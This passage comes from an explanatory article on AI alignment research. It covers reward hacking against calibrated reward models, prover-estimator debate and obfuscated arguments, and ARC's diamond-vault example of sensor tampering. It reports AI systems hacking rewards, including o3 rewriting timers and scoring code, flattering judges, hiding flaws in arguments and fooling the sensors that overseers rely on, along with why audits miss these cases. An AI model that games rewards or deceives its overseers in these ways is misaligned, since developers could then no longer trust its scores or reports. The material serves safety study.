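A capable model can also be wrong on a few cases that the auditor cannot identify. Suppose one case in 100,000 has a true probability of 0.9 but gets a score of 0.4. An auditor who can recognise these cases needs only about 20 of them, because a score of 0.4 implies 8 successes and about 18 occur. An auditor who can check only the overall average must detect a discrepancy of 0.000005, and would need about ten billion records just to make the sampling error that small. Checking only the cases with a score of 0.4 helps, but if they are 1% of all cases, this still takes about 100 million records in total.

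Recognition therefore matters more than the number of records. The planted behaviour that Goldwasser and colleagues describe is an extreme case.

Such cases may also become more common after the audit if someone like the broker in the earlier example can supply more of them. If their share rises from one in 100,000 to one half, they become 50,000 times as common. Under the earlier bound for population shifts, the tolerance on the original data would have to be below 0.000002 to keep the average error under 0.1. An audit at a tolerance of 0.01 gives no protection against this shift.

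## Would a reward model that passes such tests resist reward hacking?

Training a language model against a reward model deliberately shifts the population of responses that the reward model scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with a higher predicted reward. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its predicted reward while getting no better, or getting worse, at what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases ranging from padded answers and flattery to policies that rewrite the programs that grade them.

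*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a problem of changing populations. A reward model that predicts well on its training data may be unreliable on the responses that optimisation produces. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues show in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can score an optimised policy's responses very differently.

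### Each policy as a test

A reward model can be treated as a predictor p. An individual x is a prompt and its response, the outcome y is whether a careful human judge approves, and p(x) is the predicted chance of approval. The population is the output of the base policy, the language model before optimisation. Most reward models give a score without a fixed scale, so a developer would first have to convert it into a probability, such as the chance that a judge prefers the response to a typical one.

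Let w(x) be the probability that the optimised policy produces x divided by the probability that the base policy does, and suppose w(x) never exceeds B. By the earlier bound for population shifts, a reward model that passes the test w(x)/B at tolerance ε misestimates the optimised policy's average reward by at most Bε. Each policy that optimisation could reach therefore corresponds to a test.

Applying this to reward models is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. *HappyMap* (2023) extends Kim and colleagues' work on population shifts to other prediction problems, but keeps their assumption that the outcome rate for a given x stays the same. That assumption is more plausible for reward models than for loan applicants, because the judge evaluates the response itself. It fails if the reward model sees only a summary of the response, or if the response's quality depends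 on something outside the text.

If the reward model passes the tests for a whole set of policies, the policy with the highest predicted reward has a true reward within 2Bε of the best in the set, because the model overestimates that policy's reward by at most Bε and underestimates the best policy's reward by at most Bε. This guarantee is decision outcome indistinguishability with policies in place of decision rules.

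### The closest attempts

A limited search found no work that trains a policy against a multicalibrated reward model. The closest paper, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, multicalibrates a language model that judges pairs of responses, using groups defined by which answer comes first, which is longer and whether either comes from the judge's own model family. It reports lower calibration error on five benchmarks, including on groups that the method was not given, and more accurate predictions of human preferences. But its experiments correct verdicts on existing responses and do not train a policy that could learn to exploit the corrected scores.

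The paper also proves that listing a known bias explicitly can reduce error. A judge that always reports 0.5 confidence can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong by up to 0.5 within a group if the numerical representation of the text captures neither the group nor the judge's errors on it. Adding group membership as an input removes this source of error.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, predict whether a response is correct, and suggest reward hacking as another property to predict. They found groups based on topic can hide errors that depend on how the model reasoned. On computer-security questions where confidence was 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise.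 Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced squared error by 4.5–15.0% on four question sets, compared with topic groups alone. Fedorova and colleagues never use the scores as a training signal, because that would give the model an incentive to manipulate its written reasoning.

*InfAlign* (2024) tests ordinary calibration against a planted exploit. The experimenters added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. This suggests that calibration reduces reliance on superficial cues, but the test data were fixed, so nothing searched for a phrase that would still fool the calibrated models.

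### One flattering response in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses flatter the judge. The reward model predicts 0.9 for them, but careful judges approve only 10%. The test that picks out these responses has a discrepancy of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the reward model passes at a tolerance of ε = 0.01. A policy that produces only flattery has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.1. This policy makes flattery 100 times as common, so B is 100 and the bound Bε is 1, which allows any error.

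Only a smaller tolerance can expose the error; a larger class of tests would not help. If the reward model is exactly right about the other 99% of responses, no test with values between −1 and 1 has a discrepancy above 0.008, so the reward model passes them all. The tolerance has to be 0.0005 to keep the error below 0.05 when B is 100. Under the growth rates given earlier, and ignoring constants, that takes about 4 million judged responses for a fixed list of tests and 8 billion for multicalibration.

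The example also assumes that the judges see through the flattery. If they do not, their approval is the wrong label, just as medical cost was the wrong label for illness, and no test against their approval will reveal the error.

A policy can do harm well before all its responses are flattery. A simple way to optimise is to draw n responses and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. This makes no response more than n times as common, so B is at most n. Suppose the predictions for the other 99% of responses are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 0.8.

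| Responses drawn | Chance of choosing flattery | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The predicted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about ten draws and then collapses. The developer can use the tolerance, ε, to estimate roughly where to stop. With n draws, the true gain over an ordinary response is at least the predicted gain minus (n + 1)ε, which allows for errors about both policies. At a tolerance of 0.01, this guaranteed gain peaks at 0.23 with eight draws, and there is none at 100 draws.

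### What the developer would have to add

One remedy is to test the reward model on the policies that optimisation reaches, weighting its errors by how often they occur on those policies' responses. Twenty responses from the flattering policy would be enough to reveal the error, because the reward model predicts 18 approvals and about two would occur. But the developer needs the policy, or a good guess at it, before running the test. Covering every policy in advance would again require the very small tolerance.

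Another option is to limit how far the policy moves. If B is at most 5 and the tolerance is 0.01, the reward model overrates the policy by at most 0.05. But this also limits how much more often the policy can produce good responses. If one response in 1,000 is excellent, the policy can produce excellent responses at most 0.5% of the time.

The developer can also collect new judgements as the policy changes and use them to repair the reward model. In the example, one repair would lower the score for flattery to about 0.1, and training would no longer favour it. But as with the lender whose applicants gamed its scores, the repairs may never end. The population of responses changes with the policy, so a repair that helps on the latest responses can make the scores worse on others.

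Fresh data also correct scores that are too high much more reliably than scores that are too low. If the reward model gives an excellent kind of response a score of 0.1, the policy avoids it, so nobody collects the judgements that would raise the score. Wang and colleagues describe a related danger, in which policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

### Why unhackable rewards are so rare

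In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward, the one used in training, is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, it never ranks one fixed set of rooms above another that is worth more. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

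Even the safer proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen with probability 0.9 each earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

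The argument is simplest when the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout. Mixtures of the best and worst policies then cover every level of reward in between. If a third policy scores the same as one mixture under the true reward and a different mixture under the proxy, a mixture halfway between those two ranks above the third policy under one reward and below it under the other. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But with a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward without being constant.

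Under this translation, passing the tests does not rule out every reversal, but it limits their size. If one policy has a higher predicted reward than another, its true reward can be at most 2Bε lower. Skalse and colleagues suggest a relaxation of this kind, which would ignore reversals between policies with nearly equal true rewards. They also point out that a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice, since training may never reach the policies involved in a reversal. They advise using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

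### When more optimisation starts to hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 generated cases. The cases used small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward.

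In their geometric explanation, each policy is a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space. At first the policy moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which can lower the true reward.

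The developer can avoid any drop by stopping when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance becomes too small compared with the largest possible angle between the two rewards. This worked in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule for choosing the number of draws in the flattery example is similar. It weighs the predicted gain against an allowance for error that grows with the shift. Both rules require knowing a limit. Karwowski and colleagues' method needs the largest possible angle, and if the true angle is larger than assumed, the method may not prevent a drop. The flattery rule needs the tolerance, which an audit can at least estimate from judged responses.

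### Rare but extreme errors

How often extreme errors occur also matters. An error has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. Developers usually keep the policy close to the base policy with a KL penalty, which grows with the logarithm of w(x). *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors have light tails, loosening this penalty can raise the true reward without limit. When errors have heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the base policy.

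In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the usual assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. They model optimisation as selecting cases in which the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the selected cases. If the goal and the error are also independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, the goal rises by about 0.8 for each unit of the threshold. In one example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

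A predicted probability of approval cannot be wrong by more than 1, so converting scores to probabilities bounds the error. But the flattery example shows that a bounded error can still do damage if it falls on rare responses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's frequency by a factor proportional to e^(p(x)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, this policy flatters in 6% of responses when β is 0.2 and in 54% when β is 0.05.

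### Staying close to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and counts optimising it as reward hacking if the result has a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a controller rewarded for average traffic speed learned to make cars block highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

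They prove that

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where r is the correlation, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The term χ² is the optimised policy's average value of w(x), minus 1. In the flattery example, r is 0.94, which looks excellent, and χ² for the policy that only flatters is 99. The theorem allows this policy a loss of 0.304 compared with the base policy, and its actual loss is 0.297. For the best of ten responses, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.18, compared with 0.23 from the tolerance and 0.27 in fact.

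The theorem also suggests penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. A policy that produces only one type of response, with a base rate of 1 in 100, has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² divergence of 99. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, these become 9.2 and 9,999. The χ² penalty therefore discourages very rare responses much more strongly than the KL penalty does. The table shows true rewards for the best setting of each penalty, where higher is better.

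| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In RLHF, the two penalties differ by less than the variation between runs. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack that model too. They also chose the best setting by its true reward, which a developer would not know.

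For agents that take many steps, their results go beyond the translation. Small changes in each action can lead to very different states, and they prove that almost any penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee a gain in true reward. In the translation, x would have to be the whole sequence of steps. A policy that doubles the probability of each of ten actions makes that sequence 1,024 times as common, so a limit on B has to apply to sequences as well.

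Later work tries to make the reward or the policy robust to shifts. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. When the experimenters estimated w(x) more carefully, the policies strayed less into states the base policy never visits. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains reward models to withstand a chosen amount of shift. Accuracy on a standard benchmark improved as this amount rose to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a complete change of population, and then fell. Beyond 0.2, covering more policies therefore reduced accuracy, much as a larger B requires a smaller tolerance and more data.

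### Reward hacking in current models

Recent evidence suggests that the errors are real and unevenly spread. *Reward Hacking*, an online wiki page, gives second-hand figures from a June 2025 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It says that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the reward in 1–2% of all attempts, but eventually in every attempt at one AI research task. An audit that averaged over all tasks could miss this, but testing each task separately would find it.

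Some of o3's exploits rewrote timers or changed the scoring code. In these cases the recorded outcome is false but agrees with the reward, so comparing the two reveals no discrepancy. The auditor would need a measurement that the policy could not alter.

Rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests or programs that verify a mathematical answer, are also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues note that these checks often don't examine how the model reached its answer, so a valid argument and a fabricated one can get the same reward. They also cite evidence that a model that learns apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive and to game oversight.

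*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) corrects such a reward using a reference model. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting policy scored 78.1% against one trained with the standard reward, counting ties as half a win. The correction reduced hacking even without a KL penalty. The paper calls its reward "reference-calibrated", which is different from being calibrated against outcome frequencies. The result is therefore evidence that a better reward can help, but not that multicalibration would.

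## Has the idea been used to supervise AI systems?

A reward model learns from human judgements, so it helps little with work that nobody has the time or skill to check, such as a very large change to a program. Researchers call the problem of rewarding such work correctly "scalable oversight". One paper applies outcome indistinguishability to this problem in a proof about debates between AI systems. Neither that paper nor its October 2026 follow-up reports an experiment with language models, so the use is still theoretical.

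### Arguments that hide their flaw

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides which is right. In the recursive form, one debater splits a claim into sub-claims and the other attacks one of them, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for the person to answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one AI system reviewing another's code. The reviewer challenges one function, then one step inside it, until the only question left is which version of a library the production system uses, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

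Beth Barnes's 2020 *Debate update* described experiments with human debaters and judges. The experimenters fixed several problems with the rules, but not the last one they found, which was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which factoring illustrates. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both sides can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. Finding out which one amounts to factoring the number, which neither side can do, so the honest debater can only pick a range at random. If one claim in ten is false in every round, the chance of following the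 error through six rounds is one in a million.

A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written.

### Probabilities in place of answers

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a different solution, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025. Three new co-authors found and fixed an error in that version's main theorem, and this account follows the corrected version of July 2026. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and never has to find the flaw.

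1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The referee draws an answer with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The referee draws one combination and works out whether the claim would then be true.
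4. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction. The amount is proportional to the difference.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with it.
6. After d rounds, a person answers the question that remains, and this answer replaces the draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes also rise from each round to the next, for a reason explained below.

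In the factoring example, the estimator can assign probability 0 to the claim "this number is prime" and probability 1 to exactly one of the ten ranges containing a factor, with each range equally likely. Each sub-claim, that a given range contains no factor, then has a probability of 0.9. Every draw contains one false sub-claim, which is consistent with the 0, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. Suppose the prover picks a sub-claim and calls 0.9 too low, and a person can check that range. If the prover knows no better than chance where the factor is, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. A prover that did know could gain 0.9 by picking the range with the factor and calling 0.9 too high, but it would have to reveal which of its own sub-claims is false.

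### Where indistinguishability comes in

The proof must show that the estimator can do this against any prover, not only one whose error is hidden at random. The proof treats the prover's reward in each round as a test that takes the question, the answers to the sub-claims and the estimator's probabilities as input, and that can also query the prover. The estimator's probabilities must be outcome indistinguishable for these tests, with q yes/no outcomes at once instead of one.

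If the probabilities pass these tests at tolerance δ, replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes the prover's average reward in a round by at most δ. True answers to the sub-claims give the true answer to the claim, so the reward then depends only on whether the prover can tell if the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. This is another test, applied to the previous round, so the remaining reward is also at most δ on average. The prover therefore earns at most 2δ per round on average, apart from the small reward in step 1.

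The construction of such an estimator closely resembles the repair algorithm for multicalibration, except that each repair adjusts the probabilities of all 2^q combinations of answers, and the maximum number of repairs is proportional to 2^q/δ². Nobody could run this construction, because every repair uses the true answers. It proves that a good estimator exists and bounds its size, but training would have to find the estimator.

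### The theorem and its price

The theorem has two parts. In it, n is the length of the question in bits, and ρ measures how easily small errors in the sub-claims can overturn an argument.

- If the prover knows the answers to all the sub-claims in an argument with stability ρ, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate by being honest, however powerful the estimator is.
- For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a tolerance η. The estimator is a circuit of size at most proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², and each gate may call the prover.

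With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or 0.0156. A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly earns at most 0.0109 plus η. A developer could therefore check whether training has worked by comparing the prover's average payoff with a known threshold.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated. The table compares a proof whose 99 steps must all be correct with two cases in which a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it. The last column gives ρ³, roughly the number of three-round debates needed to produce a useful training signal.

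| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates for a useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 60 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must be correct | 1 | 99 | 970,000 |

Stability protects an honest prover from a lying estimator. Against the 99-step proof, an estimator could claim that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them. Its error would be 1 on the conclusion but only 0.01 on each step, so the prover could hardly penalise it. If ρ is 4, an estimator that is off by 0.8 on the main claim must be off by at least 0.2 on some sub-claim to look consistent, and by at least 0.05 on some sub-claim of that one. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so these smaller errors still carry a significant penalty. In the two-round example, the estimator gains 0.0125 from the lie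 in step 1 but loses at least 0.05 later, whether it returns to the truth in the first round or waits for the person to correct it.

The second half of the theorem does not need stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A prover with a true but unstable argument loses. However, a developer can conclude that the trained prover is honest only if stability holds almost always. In the two-round example, guaranteeing that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires that the conditions on the argument fail on at most one question in 6,400.

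The estimator's size is a more serious obstacle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest side's effort as comparable to the dishonest side's, which is true in that it does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are. But the factor 2^(3q) is about 134 million for nine sub-claims, and for the 99 papers it has 90 digits. The theorem therefore assumes that q is a small constant, whereas the natural way to get a small ρ is to rest an argument on many pieces of evidence. The size is only an upper bound, so a smaller estimator may exist. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists removing one of these factors, or proving that it can't be removed, as an open problem.

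### What could break it

Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised the first version for other safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), and the most useful objections are in the discussion below their post. Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anybody could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She objected that the new protocol still rejects honest arguments in which errors accumulate. She hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one.

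How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. They left open how often such evidence can be found and whether a person could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. They also hope to use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

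The theorem also assumes that the estimator can call the prover. When asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not, Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that the argument fails if the prover is much stronger. A developer can meet this condition more easily than a regulator auditing someone else's model, which is the case where a gap in computing power did the most harm.

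Another commenter asked about people who consistently rate positive-sounding claims as probable. Irving agreed that such a bias could defeat the method. The theorem treats the judge's final answer as the truth, so a prover trained under it learns to agree with the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) raises a different worry, that debaters with hidden aims can disclose information through the transcript while every move stays honest and within the rules.

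UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out a four-part plan for giving an AI system the right training signal: debate itself, a solution to obfuscated arguments, a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviour, and good human input. Even if the theorem worked perfectly, it would provide only the solution to obfuscated arguments.

### A protocol that does without it

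*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four of the corrected paper's six co-authors, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover states which sub-claims are true. The second debater then checks whether the argument is stable enough, and the prover loses at once if it is not. With a limit of ρ = 4, the ten ranges in the factoring example would fail this check, since one false range overturns the conclusion. If the argument passes, the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities based on the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

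If 66 of 99 papers are said to support a claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed. Picking one of the 66 at random finds a misdescribed paper at least 26% of the time. Over three rounds the chance is at least 1.7%, so about 174 debates would detect the misdescription with 95% probability. The full argument has about 970,000 questions at its lowest level. In general, the chance over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only through questions and answers.

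The new guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the good estimator depends on the prover it faces, so a developer would have to keep retraining it as the prover changed. The proof by Li and colleagues also does not use outcome indistinguishability. For this class of problems, there is now a more direct way to get a safe debate without it.

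### When nobody can see the tampering

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, has studied a case where the danger is being unable to tell a safe outcome from a faked one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault with cameras, and an AI system that predicts the footage extremely well. A developer could try to protect the diamond by choosing actions after which the predicted footage shows it in place. But the footage would look the same if somebody tampered with the cameras or replaced the diamond with a fake. Tests that compare predictions with footage would not detect this, because the predictions are accurate. The footage is a poor proxy for the diamond's safety, as medical cost was for illness.

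ARC hoped to find the difference between the two cases inside the predictor. In ordinary cases, it predicts a diamond on the screen because the diamond is there. In the other case, it predicts one because a forger has made the footage look right. ARC calls these different mechanisms for the same prediction. In its late 2022 post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC asks whether an efficient test can always tell two such mechanisms apart.

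Its main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if a^n leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. For example, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

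Of the 1,236 numbers up to 10,000 that pass for every a, 1,229 are prime and seven are Carmichael numbers. Someone who knew only the test could reasonably treat passing as proof that a number is prime, and would be right 99.4% of the time. But if they asked a computer for a number above 3 that passes and is a multiple of 3, it would return 561, because no prime fits. In ARC's analogy, passing is good footage, a prime is a safe diamond and a Carmichael number is a tampered camera. Searching for a plan that produces good footage is like searching for a passing number with an extra property, and the search can find a rare case of tampering if that is easier to reach than a safe diamond. The flattering responses that training made common exploited a reward model in the same way.

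The Miller-Rabin test is a better test for primes than the Fermat test. It uses the fact that, when dividing by a prime, only 1 and −1 have a square that leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 cannot be prime. But the Fermat test gives no obvious hint of how to build a better one, and mathematicians used it for a long time without a robust alternative. ARC worries that training might find only the equivalent of the Fermat test. The predictor would then, in some sense, lack the information needed to answer honestly if asked whether the diamond was safe.

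### ARC's odds, then and now

The 2022 post offers a guess of "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the principle "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The principle is a broad claim because it would cover every possible computation. The post reports no clear counterexample, but the failure to find one is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

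If the principle is false, ARC expects several other approaches to fail too. If no efficient computation can draw a distinction, rewarding a model for honest answers cannot teach it that distinction, and studying the model's internals cannot reveal it. The post suggests three alternatives.

- Make the sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task properly is easier.
- Make them hard enough that nobody corrupts them by accident, and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt.
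- Define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that the model does.

Experiments have had mixed results. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag unusual internal activity in models with deliberately planted quirks. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's follow-up, *MAD research update 2*, found that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for a Llama model than for a Mistral model trained in the same way. These are small models, and the results don't rule out a better detector.

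ARC has since changed its emphasis. Its October 2024 overview still lists telling mechanisms apart as one use of its work on explanations. By the summer of 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes a broader plan to find explanations of how a trained network works and use them to predict its behaviour in new situations. The plan bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that the explanation is not much harder to find than the behaviour itself. The director thinks the first is very likely but puts the odds of the second at "less than 50-50". The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. These estimates are for a different and larger programme, so they are not revisions of the 20% estimate. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why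 he became sceptical of the approach.

### Who cannot tell, and who pays for it

In prover-estimator debate, a prover trying to get a claim accepted earns almost nothing from the later rounds if it cannot find an error in the estimator's probabilities, so a claim that nobody can resolve fails. In the vault, by contrast, a plan goes ahead if the footage looks good to the overseer, so a theft that the overseer cannot tell from a safe outcome can go ahead too.

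The two cases also differ in when optimisation against the tests begins. The estimator in the proof responds to a particular prover and the claims it makes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for every update to the prover. A predictor used for planning learns from ordinary footage before a search looks for actions that produce the footage the developer wants. For the vault, the equivalent of the extra estimator updates would be to keep collecting cases of tampering and checking them by other means, which is possible only if somebody can recognise the tampering.

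A developer could adopt the debate's default and reject any plan whose success nobody can verify. ARC similarly says that when debate fails, it may produce an AI system that is merely less useful than its rivals. ARC adds that a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic, because other developers might deploy the more capable and less safe system. And the default would protect the diamond only if the final judge could check the vault by some means other than the cameras.
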